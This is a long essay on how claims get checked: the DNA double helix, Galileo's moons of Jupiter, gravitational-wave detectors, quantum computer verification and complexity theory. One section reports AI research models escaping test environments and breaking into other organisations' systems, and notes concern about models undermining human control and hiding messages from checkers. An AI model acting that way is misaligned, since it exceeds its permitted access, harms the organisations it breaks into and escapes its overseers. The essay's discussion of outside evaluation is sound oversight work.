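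The picture is informative because of how helices scatter X-rays, which Alex Stokes at King's and, separately, Crick and two colleagues had worked out. A helix produces bright patches along evenly spaced horizontal lines. Wilkins, Stokes and Wilson explain in *Molecular Structure of Deoxypentose Nucleic Acids* (1953) that the brightness along the nth line from the centre follows the square of a Bessel function, Jₙ. The first peak of Jₙ lies further out as n increases, so the innermost patches spread outwards from line to line and form an X. The spacing of the lines gives the helix's repeat, which is 34 Å for the B form. If identical units sit at equal heights along the helix, a strong spot also appears on the vertical axis. In Franklin's picture this spot corresponds to a spacing of 3.4 Å and falls on the tenth line, so there are ten units in each repeat.

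Bragg now lifted his ban, partly because he did not want to lose to Pauling again. In February Perutz gave Crick a report on the King's unit that Perutz had received as a member of a Medical Research Council committee. The report gave the symmetry of the A form's crystals, C2, which Franklin had established by November 1951. A crystal with this symmetry is unchanged after half a turn about an axis at right angles to the fibre. A DNA chain has a direction, because the two ends of each sugar differ, and the half-turn reverses that direction. Each chain must therefore have a partner running the other way.

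Crick saw this at once because the haemoglobin crystals he was studying for his doctorate had the same symmetry. Franklin had known the measurement for more than a year without drawing the same conclusion. She later told Klug, who worked with her on viruses, that she could have kicked herself.

The symmetry ruled out the model that Watson was then building. His two chains ran in the same direction, and each took 68 Å and 20 units to complete a turn. Because one chain sat half a turn behind the other, the whole structure still repeated every 34 Å, which matched the picture. In Crick's version, the chains ran in opposite directions and each completed a turn in 34 Å with ten units, so each unit was rotated by 36 degrees from the last instead of 18. Since both versions repeated every 34 Å, the symmetry, measured from the other form of DNA, was needed to choose between them.

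Watson still had to work out how the bases fit between the chains. He tried pairing each base with another of the same kind until Jerry Donohue, a chemist who shared his office, told him he was using the wrong chemical forms. With the right ones, Watson found that adenine could bond to thymine and guanine to cytosine, and that the two pairs had almost exactly the same shape. Either pair could therefore fit between the chains, either way round, without making the molecule bulge.

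### The constraints it met

Some of the evidence the new model had to fit came from people who had never taken an X-ray picture. Erwin Chargaff had analysed DNA from many species and found that it always contained about as much adenine as thymine and as much guanine as cytosine. In 1947 a group at Nottingham added acid or alkali to carefully prepared DNA. *The discovery of hydrogen bonds in DNA* (Harding, Channell and Phillips-Jones, 2018) describes how parts of the bases that should have reacted did not do so until the solution became strongly acidic or alkaline. At about the same points, the thick solution suddenly became runny. The Nottingham chemists inferred that hydrogen bonds between bases had shielded those parts until the bonds broke. They could not tell whether the bonds joined separate chains or parts of one chain, although one of them, Michael Creeth, included a sketch in his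 1948 thesis of a two-chain molecule with the bases inside.

| Constraint | Source | How the double helix met it |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing of 3.4 Å along the fibre | Astbury's and Franklin's pictures | Flat base pairs stack 3.4 Å apart |
| Repeat of 34 Å in the B form | Franklin's pictures | Ten pairs make one full turn |
| Diameter of about 20 Å | X-ray work at King's | Phosphorus atoms lie 10 Å from the axis |
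| C2 symmetry in the A form | Franklin's measurements | The two chains run in opposite directions |
| High water content | Franklin's measurements | Phosphates lie outside, within reach of water and metal ions |
| Equal adenine and thymine, equal guanine and cytosine | Chargaff's analyses | Each base bonds only with its partner |
| Hydrogen bonds between bases | Nottingham experiments | Hydrogen bonds hold each pair together |
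| Known bond lengths, angles and atomic sizes | Studies of small molecules | Both kinds of pair fit a regular backbone |

Watson and Crick knew about all of these, at least in outline, before they finished, so the table shows that their model fits data they already had. That is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because builders keep adjusting a model until it fits. It is still considerable evidence, since Pauling had adjusted his model for weeks without getting even the chemistry right. One agreement was also unplanned. Watson had not used the C2 symmetry when he looked for the pairs, yet the bonds joining each pair to its two sugars turned out to be related by that symmetry.

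Chargaff's ratios are harder to classify. Klug presents them as an automatic consequence of the base pairing, which would make them a successful test of the model. But Chargaff had told Watson and Crick about the ratios in the spring of 1952, and Hager describes them as the clue that led the two men to think about bases lined up inside the molecule. If Hager is right, the ratios helped to shape the model and can't count as fully independent support for it.

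### The three papers of April 1953

*Nature* published three papers on DNA on 25 April 1953. The first, *A Structure for Deoxyribose Nucleic Acid* (Watson and Crick, 1953), was a little over a page long. In it, Watson and Crick objected to Pauling and Corey's model, described their own structure and noted that its base pairing suggested a possible way of copying genes. They judged the earlier published X-ray data too poor for a rigorous test, and wrote that their structure "must be regarded as unproved" until it had been checked against more precise measurements.

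The next two papers supplied some of those measurements. Wilkins, Stokes and Wilson argued that DNA was helical and had the same structure in living things as in purified samples. They noted that the pictures did not show the sequence of bases, so they were not claiming to have seen the pairing. Franklin and Gosling argued that the phosphates were on the outside, and called their general ideas "not inconsistent with the model" (quoted on the blog Sandwalk, 2007).

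The helical pattern and the 34 Å repeat reported in the King's papers did little to confirm the double helix, because Watson and Crick had already used both to build their model. Watson had seen the B-form picture, and both men had used the committee's report. Anyone reading the three papers together could still have taken the King's results as independent confirmation, since Watson and Crick stated that they had not known the details of those results when they devised the structure, although they thanked the King's group for general knowledge of its unpublished work. In a longer account in 1954, they acknowledged that without the King's data their structure would have been "most unlikely, if not impossible".

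Franklin's own reasoning, however, did not depend on the model. Klug found a draft of her paper dated 17 March, the day before Watson and Crick's manuscript reached King's. It already described the B form as two helical chains on a common axis, with the phosphates outside and one chain displaced along the axis by 13 Å, three-eighths of a turn. She had not found the base pairs or realised that the chains of the B form ran in opposite directions. Where the two accounts overlapped, Franklin had reached the same answer as Watson and Crick from much the same data, but by different reasoning. That agreement helps to rule out a mistake in the reasoning, but it would not have exposed a fault in the data.

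In Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress*, the philosopher Alessandra Buccella writes that no empirical test could verify the double helix when researchers first proposed it in 1953, and that the proposal was based on the reasoning skills of experts. Her claim about testing is true if verification means locating the atoms without assuming a model, which nobody did for more than 25 years. But the tests available in 1953 could rule out a wrong structure, and they had already ruled out two. They could have ruled out the double helix too, for instance if Chargaff had found twice as much adenine as thymine. Expert reasoning was also not enough on its own, since Pauling, the leading structural chemist of the day, got the structure wrong when working from poor pictures.

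### Tests with new measurements

To test the model properly, people needed measurements that had not been used to build it. They did not need to repeat the years of false starts behind it, because the published structure specified where the atoms should be, and anyone with suitable data could check those positions.

Franklin and Gosling made the first such comparison in July 1953. They showed that a two-chain helix would account for the Patterson map they had calculated from the A form. Watson and Crick had designed their model around the B form, and had used the A form's symmetry but not the intensities behind this map. Franklin had been using the map to try to find the structure, but it was now more useful for checking one.

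Wilkins and his colleagues then spent about seven years on better fibres, better cameras and computer calculations. They refined the model against the new intensities, with the same risk of overfitting as in protein work. In *The molecular configuration of nucleic acids*, Wilkins (1962) therefore put most weight on the same basic structure explaining three forms of DNA, the A and B forms and a partly dried C form. He compared the problem to working out the shape of a folding chair from its shadow, which is easier if someone folds the chair a little. He also reported similar patterns from the sperm heads of squid-like animals, so purification had not created the structure.

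These checks supported the helix and its dimensions, but provided weaker evidence for the base pairing. A fibre pattern averages over all the sequences in the sample, and even the best maps showed the outline of an average base pair without separate atoms. Wilkins acknowledged that where the bases might bond in other ways, his group had to use the X-ray data to show that only the proposed arrangement worked. Neidle (2021) writes in *Beyond the double helix* that a small minority continued to doubt the structure because it depended on model-building.

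Arthur Kornberg and his colleagues tested the direction of the chains with biochemistry rather than X-rays. In work published in 1961, they measured how often each base follows each of the others along a chain. Where adenine is followed by guanine on one chain, the other chain has thymine opposite the adenine and cytosine opposite the guanine. If the chains run in opposite directions, the second chain reads cytosine and then thymine, so the sequence AG should be as common as CT. If they run in the same direction, AG should be as common as TC. The measured frequencies matched the prediction for opposite directions. Watson and Crick could not have adjusted their 1953 model to fit these frequencies, because nobody had measured them yet.

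In 1958, Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl tested Watson and Crick's suggestion that DNA is copied when its two chains separate and each serves as a template for a new partner. They grew bacteria in food containing a heavy form of nitrogen until all their DNA was heavy, then switched them to ordinary nitrogen. They spun samples of DNA at high speed in a salt solution that was denser towards the bottom of the tube, so that DNA of each density collected in its own band.

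After one round of copying, all the DNA lay in a single band halfway between heavy and light. If the original molecule had stayed whole and produced an entirely new one, there would have been a heavy band and a light band. After two rounds, half the DNA was in the middle band and half in the light one, which also ruled out copying that mixed old and new material evenly through every chain. Klug regards this as the proof of the copying mechanism, which did not follow automatically from the structure. But the experiment did not test whether the chains wind round each other, since two chains lying side by side could separate and be copied in the same way, probably more easily.

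### Side-by-side chains

In the 1970s, groups in New Zealand and India proposed such a structure. They kept the Watson–Crick pairs and the opposite directions of the chains, but had the chains twist alternately to the right and to the left, about half a turn each way. The chains would then lie more or less side by side and could separate without unwinding. Supporters claimed that this structure agreed with the fibre patterns about as well as the double helix did. Crystallographers disputed this. Chargaff's ratios, Kornberg's frequencies and Meselson and Stahl's bands could not settle the argument, because both structures would give the same results.

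The two structures differ sharply in DNA whose ends join to form a ring, as in some viruses. Each chain is then a closed loop, and the number of times one loop winds round the other, called the linking number, can't change unless something cuts a chain. A double helix of 5,000 base pairs, with about ten pairs to a turn, has a linking number of about 500. In a side-by-side structure the left-handed and right-handed stretches cancel, so the number should be close to zero.

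James Wang at Harvard measured the winding in 1979 using DNA rings whose lengths differed by between 1 and 58 base pairs. He used an electric field to pull them through a gel, where rings with different linking numbers move at different speeds. He calculated from the shift in the bands as the rings got longer that DNA gains one full turn for every 10.4 base pairs added, whereas side-by-side chains would have gained almost none.

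Charles Weissmann's group in Zurich took single-stranded rings with matching sequences that had never been linked and let them pair up. If the strands of natural DNA lay side by side, the paired rings should have behaved like ordinary DNA, but they behaved quite differently. Crick, Wang and William Bauer brought these arguments together the same year and concluded, without needing diffraction, that the chains of natural DNA do wind round each other. Wang's figure also improved on the 1953 model's ten base pairs per turn.

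### Single crystals

In the 1970s, chemists learned to make short pieces of DNA with a chosen sequence in large enough quantities to crystallise. A crystal of identical molecules gives much more detailed data than a fibre, and crystallographers could use heavy atoms to recover the phases without assuming a structure. Richard Dickerson, Horace Drew and their colleagues solved the structure of a piece twelve base pairs long in this way. Klug dates the solution to 1979, and they published it in 1980.

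The crystal contained a right-handed double helix with chains running in opposite directions and the pairs Watson and Crick had proposed. Neidle calls this structure the formal validation of their model at the atomic level, 27 years after they published it. It also showed details that a fibre could not, including variations in shape from one pair to the next and an orderly row of water molecules along one groove. The average number of pairs per turn was slightly above ten. A crystal of a short synthetic piece is an imperfect guide to long natural DNA, because neighbouring molecules in a crystal can distort each other and some sequences take the A form in crystals but mostly the B form in solution. The ring experiments used long DNA in solution, so crystal packing could not affect their results.

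At about the same time, other crystallographers grew crystals from very salty solutions of DNA pieces in which cytosine and guanine alternate, and found a left-handed double helix. It has the same base pairs, and its strands still run in opposite directions, with twelve pairs to a turn. In 1954 Watson and Crick had argued that a left-handed helix would force atoms too close together, but they had assumed that every unit along the backbone has the same shape. In the left-handed crystals the shape alternates from one unit to the next, so the backbone zigzags. Their assumption was reasonable for the B form, and the data from fibres, which average over every sequence, had given them no reason to question it.

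## Discoveries that only the same kind of instrument can check

Researchers could use Wang's DNA rings to test the double helix without X-rays. Checking is harder when only one kind of instrument can detect the thing in dispute. In March 1610 Galileo Galilei, a professor of mathematics at Padua, announced that four moons circled Jupiter. Anyone who doubted him needed a telescope to check, and many doubters distrusted telescopes.

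### Jupiter's moons

Galileo first saw three of Jupiter's moons on 7 January 1610 and took them for stars. They lay in a straight line, two to the east of Jupiter and one to the west, but the next night all three were to the west. He supposed that Jupiter had moved past them, although his tables showed it moving the other way. On 10 January he could see only two, both to the east, and after one more night he concluded they were not fixed stars. He found a fourth on 13 January. His book, *Sidereus Nuncius* ("The Starry Messenger"), records more than sixty arrangements of the moons over forty-four nearly consecutive nights.

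In April Galileo took his telescope to Bologna and invited a group of scholars to look. His log records two of Jupiter's moons on the first night and four on the second, but his guests could not make them out. Two of the guests, the astronomer Giovanni Antonio Magini and his assistant Martin Horky, attributed the moons to an optical illusion, according to *Martin Horky*, a page from Florence's science history museum, IMSS. Horky told Johannes Kepler, the imperial mathematician in Prague, that the telescope worked wonders on earthly objects but gave false images of the sky, where it made some known stars appear double. Others refused to look at all. Wootton's *Galileo's telescopes* names Cesare Cremonini, a friend of Galileo's and the highest-paid academic in Italy.

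Horky's suspicion was reasonable. In *Replication or Monopoly?*, Biagioli (2001) lists double images, coloured fringes and blurring among the faults of early telescopes. He accepts that someone who looked for only a few minutes could fairly have taken the moons for artefacts of the instrument.

Kepler had endorsed the discovery without seeing it. The telescopes in Prague magnified ten times at most, except for one that magnified twenty times but gave a poor image. In August he asked Galileo for a better one. Galileo replied that his best was in the Grand Duke of Tuscany's gallery and that he had taken apart his lens-grinding machine. But he was sending telescopes to princes and cardinals. Biagioli argues that Galileo expected other astronomers to confirm the moons easily and feared that they would then beat him to the next discovery.

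Kepler borrowed a telescope that Galileo had sent to the Elector of Cologne. In late August and early September he and several friends looked at Jupiter, and each drew what he saw in chalk before they compared drawings. They saw three of the moons. Because they drew separately, they could not have talked one another into seeing them. But Galileo had made the lenses, so a fault in his workmanship could still have misled everyone.

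Telescopes from other makers answered that doubt. Antonio Santini, a Venetian merchant with no particular training in optics, had already built one and seen the moons in May. *Galileo knowledge of optics and the functioning of the telescope revised* (2013) reports that the mathematicians around Christopher Clavius at the Collegio Romano, the Jesuits' college in Rome, at first had "little success" with their own telescope. Galileo advised Clavius to build a sturdy mount, because even the observer's pulse could shake the image. He did not mention that he also covered the outer part of the front lens, where the glass was least accurately shaped, though he had told a Florentine courtier about this in January.

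The Jesuits succeeded in seeing Jupiter's moons with telescopes that Santini sent them and others that they built themselves. By the end of the year one of them, Christoph Grienberger, had made a telescope from Santini magnify 34 times by altering its eyepiece. They saw the moons from 22 November, but Clavius told Santini after several nights that they were still unsure whether these were planets. On 17 December Clavius confirmed the discovery to Galileo. When Cardinal Robert Bellarmine asked the college for its opinion in April 1611, its mathematicians again accepted the moons. Clavius was less willing to accept that Earth's Moon had mountains, and thought that patches of different density might explain what the telescope showed.

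### How observers came to trust the telescope

Observers could check a telescope's accuracy by looking through it at something on Earth and then going to see the object up close. In August 1609 Galileo took Venetian senators up a bell tower, where they saw ships through his telescope two hours or more before anyone could see them with the naked eye. At a party on a hill in Rome in 1611, guests used his telescope to read an inscription on the Lateran, about two miles away.

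Horky conceded that the telescope worked on Earth, but objected that this did not show that it worked on the sky. The objection was fair, because a lens fault that hardly affects the view of a sunlit building can produce a false image beside a bright point on a dark background.

The better evidence was the way the moons moved. A flawed lens might put spurious dots beside Jupiter, but there was no reason to expect those dots to move back and forth along the same line from night to night. Biagioli thinks this explains why Galileo filled about 40 per cent of his book with the moons' positions. It also explains the failure at Bologna, where the guests had only two nights and an unfamiliar instrument.

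Galileo then worked out how long each of the four moons took to orbit Jupiter. In 1612 he published periods close to the modern values, and the next year he published predictions of where the moons would be over the following weeks. Astronomers still needed telescopes to test his predictions. But if different telescopes in different cities showed the moons where Galileo had predicted, flaws in the lenses could hardly explain the sightings.

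### The experimenter's regress

In the 1980s the sociologist Harry Collins argued that such reasoning can be circular. To know whether a detector works, experimenters need to check that it gives the right result. But when they disagree about what the right result is, they need a working detector to find out. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. Voleti (2021), in *Experimenter's Regress*, compares it to an old puzzle in philosophy, in which people need a reliable method to identify true beliefs but need some true beliefs to tell which methods are reliable.

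Collins's main example was Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland who was looking for gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. He hung up aluminium cylinders weighing more than a tonne and fitted them with sensors, because a passing wave should make a cylinder ring very faintly. Heat and passing lorries also make it ring, so Weber looked for jumps in the sensor readings that occurred simultaneously in two cylinders about 1,000 kilometres apart. In 1969 he announced that he had found them.

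Other physicists built bars and found nothing. Weber's critics concluded that waves of the strength he reported did not exist, but it was also possible that their own detectors were bad. Nobody could tell which explanation was right without knowing which detectors were good, and nobody had observed a gravitational wave to test them on. Collins concluded that the experiments alone could not settle the matter. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) summarises his view that an agreement from outside the experimental procedures has to settle it.

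Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher of science, replied that physicists break it by calibration, feeding an instrument a known signal to see whether it responds correctly. Weber's critics gave their bars small electrical pushes of known energy, and their method of analysis picked out these pushes better than Weber's did. Weber answered that real waves might have a different shape, which his method would catch. Some critics then ran his method on their data and still found nothing.

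Weber also made mistakes unrelated to the physics of gravitational waves. He reported that his bar and one in Rochester, New York, had recorded jumps at the same times, but the two laboratories had labelled their records by different clocks. The matching jumps were actually four hours apart, so his analysis could evidently produce coincidences from unrelated noise. By 1975, according to Nautilus, physicists agreed that he had not substantiated his claim.

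Collins replied that an electrical push is only a stand-in for a gravitational wave. He thought Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept that the two act on a bar in the same way. Allan Franklin, in *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, grants that this was an unusual case and argues that experimenters seldom have such trouble with their stand-ins. He also points to another of Collins's examples, a scientist who struggled to copy a colleague's laser. Collins had written that there was never any doubt about when a laser was working.

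Collins is right that no calibration can force a determined opponent to concede. But an opponent who keeps adding assumptions to protect a result makes that result less believable. The four-hour error also did not depend on what anyone thought about gravitational waves. The regress is most serious when the stand-in itself is in doubt and the checkers can find no such ordinary error.

The physicists who later ran LIGO, a pair of American detectors that bounce laser light between mirrors, took calibration further. In September 2010 a few of them secretly moved the mirrors to imitate a passing gravitational wave. Their colleagues found the signal and drafted a paper announcing it before they learned, in March 2011, that it was fake. In 2015 LIGO detected a real wave that was too weak for Weber's bars to register. It moved the mirrors by a few thousandths of the width of a proton.

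### Agreement between different kinds of instrument

Sometimes a second kind of instrument becomes available and solves the problem. The philosopher Ian Hacking based an argument on such a case in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). Electron microscopes showed small dark dots in platelets, the blood cells that help clots to form, and biologists wondered whether the microscope had produced them. They placed platelets on a tiny grid with labelled squares and photographed them with an electron microscope. When they looked at the same squares with a fluorescence microscope, which detects light given off by stained material, they saw the dots in the same places.

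An electron microscope sends a beam of electrons through the specimen, while a fluorescence microscope collects visible light. Each can create artefacts, but for different reasons, so there is no reason to expect both to create the same ones in the same grid squares. Hacking thought it would be a preposterous coincidence if they did so repeatedly. He also pointed out that people had drawn the grid at a large size and then shrunk it, so they knew which letters were on it, and every kind of microscope showed those letters. The grid could therefore be used to calibrate the microscopes as well as to locate features of the specimen.

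The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that scientists treat the features that persist from one instrument to another as real and dismiss the rest as noise, so some of the agreement comes from their own selection. This is a good reason to ask how the instruments were set up. If a technician adjusts the second microscope until it shows the disputed dots, their appearance is no longer independent evidence. But technicians can adjust it using the grid alone, which makes the objection much weaker.

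The specimens also have to be independent. For years, electron microscopes in many laboratories showed folded membranes inside bacteria, which biologists named mesosomes. Most biologists now think the chemicals used to prepare the bacteria created these membranes, because the membranes are absent from bacteria frozen very quickly instead. Each additional laboratory that used the same chemicals had repeated the error.

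The detection of gravitational waves passed a test like Hacking's in August 2017. LIGO and the Italian detector Virgo recorded waves from two colliding neutron stars, the dense remains of burnt-out stars. A satellite picked up a burst of gamma rays less than two seconds later, and within a day ordinary telescopes had found a new point of light in the part of the sky the waves had come from.

### Quantum computers

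A quantum computer works with qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. Describing 60 qubits fully can take 2⁶⁰ numbers, about a billion billion, so ordinary computers soon cannot simulate the machine as qubits are added. If a quantum computer factors a large number, anyone can check the result by multiplying the factors, as Cole's readers could, but other outputs have no such shortcut.

In October 2025 Google described a calculation on its Willow chip that it estimated would take one of the fastest supercomputers about 13,000 times as long. The company called the result verifiable because another quantum computer of similar quality could repeat it. Repeating it on a second chip of the same design would be weak evidence, like Kepler's use of Galileo's lenses. A machine that uses trapped ions, which are electrically charged atoms, would be a better check because it is affected by different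 kinds of noise than Willow's superconducting circuits. Engineers can also test the chip on smaller problems that an ordinary computer can solve, but as with testing a telescope on a distant inscription, success there may not carry over to the cases that can't be checked directly.

Urmila Mahadev, then at Berkeley, found a way to check a quantum computer's results without a second quantum computer. Earlier methods required the checker to have at least a small quantum device, or to question two quantum computers that could not communicate with each other. In her 2018 protocol, an ordinary computer checks a single quantum computer by exchanging four messages with it.

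The quantum computer prepares a state that records every step of its calculation. Two kinds of measurement on the qubits are enough to show, statistically, whether the record is faulty. The checker cannot make these measurements, so it has to get the quantum computer to make them and report the true results.

1. The checker secretly decides which kind of measurement it wants on each qubit. It hides each decision in a mathematical function, keeps the key and sends the functions.
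2. The quantum computer applies the functions to its qubits and sends back the outputs, which commits it to a particular state.
3. The checker chooses at random between a test and a measurement, and announces which it wants.
4. In a test, the quantum computer must supply inputs that give the outputs it reported, and the checker confirms that they do. In a measurement, it sends results that the checker decodes with the key.

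The checker hides its choice of measurements from the quantum computer, so the machine cannot tailor its results to them. The machine must also commit before the checker reveals whether it will run a test. Mahadev proved that if a machine reliably passes the tests, its measurement results must look like those from a real quantum state. Over many repetitions, a machine with a false answer would almost certainly fail.

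Her proof depends on a problem called Learning with Errors. Suppose someone hides a list of numbers and gives out many sums calculated from them. School algebra recovers the list if the sums are exact, but if each sum is slightly wrong, the task appears to be extremely hard, even for quantum computers, though nobody has proved this. With a fast enough algorithm, a dishonest operator of a quantum computer could learn what the functions hide and cheat. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm that would have solved some versions of the problem, but eight days later he acknowledged an error that invalidated it.

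Cryptographers still relied on LWE in 2026. *Time-Delayed Publicly Verifiable Quantum Computation for Classical Verifiers* (2026) lists it as the assumption behind Mahadev's protocol and notes that the protocol is not publicly verifiable. Someone who only reads the four messages cannot check the answer and has to trust the person who held the keys. *How to Verify that a Small Device is Quantum, Unconditionally* (2025) does not need this assumption, but its guarantee covers only quantum computers with limited memory.

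Other researchers have tried to reduce the resources that verification requires. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation with Quasilinear Resources, from Compiled Nonlocal Games* (2026) aims for total work that grows only slightly faster than the calculation itself. For some problems, the quantum computer also needs a special quantum state as evidence for its answer. Earlier protocols used up many copies of that state, and making the state may be as hard as solving the problem. The protocol in *How to Classically Verify a Quantum Cat without Killing It* (Kalai, Khurana and Raizes, 2026) needs one copy and returns it almost undisturbed. It also relies on a form of LWE.

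Hardware has lagged behind the theory. In 2023 physicists and computer scientists reported running simpler tests from the same family on a trapped-ion machine. The tests used at most 11 qubits, few enough that an ordinary computer could have imitated the machine.

### Instruments that outsiders cannot use

Clavius could build a telescope when Galileo did not send him one, but people outside an AI company cannot easily build their own copy of a model that the company has not released. The computer security researcher Thorsten Holz raised this problem in *Science* in August 2026, shortly after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but writes that outsiders had no way to "discover, reproduce, or verify" what had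 happened.

The organisations that the models broke into may have had records that could confirm the intrusions, but those records would contain little about how the company had set up the test or how often its models had tried the same thing before. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, contrasts the break-ins with mathematical results that an OpenAI system produced that summer, which came with proofs that mathematicians could check for themselves. Taylor runs an AI company and wants public, standardised testing tools with formal reasoning checks.

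A company can allow some checks without handing over its model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing. AVERI wanted to keep its questions secret so that Google could not train on them, and Google wanted to keep secret the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The encrypted questions and weights went into a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, after both sides approved the code that would run there. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. But the trial involved a small model already on sale, and putting questions to a model cannot reconstruct an incident that happened during a company's internal tests.

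For that, outsiders need to see the company's records and talk to its staff. In September 2026 leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warned that this might achieve little if the evaluators lacked resources or the companies ignored their findings. In AI Evaluator Forum's public letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked for evaluators to keep full editorial control and to refuse any payment that depends on what they find.

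Galileo said how many moons there were and where to look, so Clavius could test his claim. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an evaluator could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra also writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

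## What a weak checker can establish in theory

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. For questions with a definite yes or no answer, theorists have proved that a checker with little computing power can confirm a surprising amount, even when the producer is vastly more powerful and may be lying.

### Certificates and the class NP

In this theory, a problem is a yes-or-no question that applies to many inputs, such as whether a given number has a factor below a given limit. A problem belongs to the class NP if every input whose answer is yes has a certificate, a piece of extra information that makes the answer quick to check. For Cole's number, either factor can serve as the certificate. A check is quick if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Theorists call this polynomial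 time. The certificate's length must be limited in the same way. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without a certificate.

The standard example of an NP problem is satisfiability. One version of it is 3-SAT, which 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, explains as a puzzle about switches. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in the named position. The question is whether any setting of the switches obeys all the rules. Here is a puzzle with switches A, B and C:

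1. A on, B on or C on
2. A off, B on or C off
3. A on, B off or C on
4. A off, B off or C off

One certificate is "A on, B off, C off". A checker reads down the list and finds that A satisfies rules 1 and 3, C satisfies rule 2 and B satisfies rule 4. A computer could check a setting of a thousand switches against several thousand rules in a tiny fraction of a second, whereas trying every setting would be infeasible.

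By definition, NP includes only problems whose yes answers are easy to check, so it doesn't show that checking is generally easier than finding. Even within NP, nobody knows whether finding is ever much harder than checking, which is the P versus NP question.

NP also guarantees short certificates only for yes answers. In the puzzle above, each rule excludes exactly one of the eight settings, which leaves four solutions. All eight possible rules together would exclude every setting, and a reader could check this by counting. With 300 switches there are more settings than atoms in the observable universe. Nobody knows a general way to write a short certificate that none of them works, and most theorists doubt that one exists. Some problems do have short certificates for both answers. A composite number's factors certify that it is composite, and Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime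 number has a short certificate that it is prime.

### Programs that halt

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, gives an example from outside NP in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since one instruction is enough. But no procedure can correctly determine whether every program halts.

The reason goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. Suppose a program H could always correctly determine whether a given program halts. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of H's answer. If H answers "halts", D loops for ever, and if H answers "runs for ever", D stops. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

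Several people replied that Wentworth's producer had not finished the job, because the program came with no evidence that it halts. If the producer must also supply a proof, the checker only has to follow it, and can send back any program whose proof is missing or too hard. One of the people who replied noted that "verification" can mean deciding whether a program computes a given function, which is undecidable in general, or checking whether a given text is a valid proof that it does, which is easy for a computer.

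Anyone can produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes. A checker who receives only the product has no known quick way to confirm that it has two prime factors, and would have to factor it. If the producer also supplies the primes, the checker only has to multiply them and test that each is prime. The producer already has the primes, so supplying them takes no extra computation.

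A checker that rejects every program submitted without a readable proof that it halts is protected from false acceptances, but it will make some false rejections, because some programs halt for reasons that the producer can't prove. People already accept this tradeoff. As one commenter noted, many websites allow only simple formatting marks and refuse web code written by their users, because it is hard to tell whether a given piece is harmless. They therefore reject a lot of harmless code.

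Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objected that P and NP classify problems without tying them to any one way of proving their answers. With a fixed kind of proof, producing can be easier than checking, as Wentworth found. But if people are free to choose the kind of proof, checking need never be harder than producing. Given any procedure that finds proofs for a problem whenever they exist, the checker can accept a blank page as the proof and run the procedure to see whether the answer is yes. This doesn't help a weak checker, who would have to do all of the producer's work, and Kosoy regards it as the trivial part. In Kosoy's view, the substantial claim is that for some problems checking is feasible with a suitable kind of proof, while producing is infeasible with any kind.

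Negative claims remain difficult to verify despite these replies. One participant in the discussion attributed this to having to cover every possible input, especially when an adversary chooses the input to fool the checker. Another gave the example of a plan that might contain a hidden message. Anyone who finds the message can point to it, but if there isn't one, showing the checker the plan does little to establish that, and the producer may have nothing better to show. Similarly, a programmer can usually confirm a security flaw once someone has described it, but would struggle to confirm that a program has none.

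### Asking questions instead of reading a proof

A checker who can't test a claim directly can sometimes test it by questioning the producer. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two cards that look identical to her, and a friend tells her that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her friend whether she swapped them. If the cards are the same colour, he can only guess, and his chance of being right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. If he is right every time, she has good grounds to believe that the cards differ, even though she can't see the difference herself.

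Strictly, she has learned only that he can tell them apart, which he might do from a crease in one of them. The test also works only if the friend can't see the coin.

An interactive proof is a more general version of this. The checker runs in polynomial time, makes random choices and exchanges messages with the producer. If the claim is true, a producer that follows the rules can convince the checker. If the claim is false, no producer can do so except with small probability, however much computing power it has. This second property is called soundness, and repeating the procedure can make the probability of error as small as the checker likes.

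### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol lets a checker confirm the total of an enormous number of values while calculating only one of them. A very small case shows how it works. The producer and the checker agree on the formula

g(x, y) = 2x + xy + 3

and on working modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. The producer claims that the values of g add up to 17 when x and y are each 0 or 1. There are only four values, 3, 3, 5 and 6, so anyone can add them up directly, but the checker will manage without.

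1. The producer sends the polynomial 5X + 6. It is supposed to be g(X, 0) + g(X, 1), the sum with x left open. The checker puts in 0 and 1, gets 6 and 11, and confirms that they add up to 17.
2. The checker picks a number from 0 to 96 at random, in this case 10, and announces it. At 10, the polynomial equals 56, so the producer now has to defend the claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) is 56.
3. The producer sends 10Y + 23, which is supposed to be g(10, Y). At 0 and 1 this gives 23 and 33, which add up to 56 as they should.
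4. The checker picks a second random number, 7, where 10Y + 23 equals 93. The checker then calculates g(10, 7) without help. It is 20 + 70 + 3 = 93, so the checker accepts.

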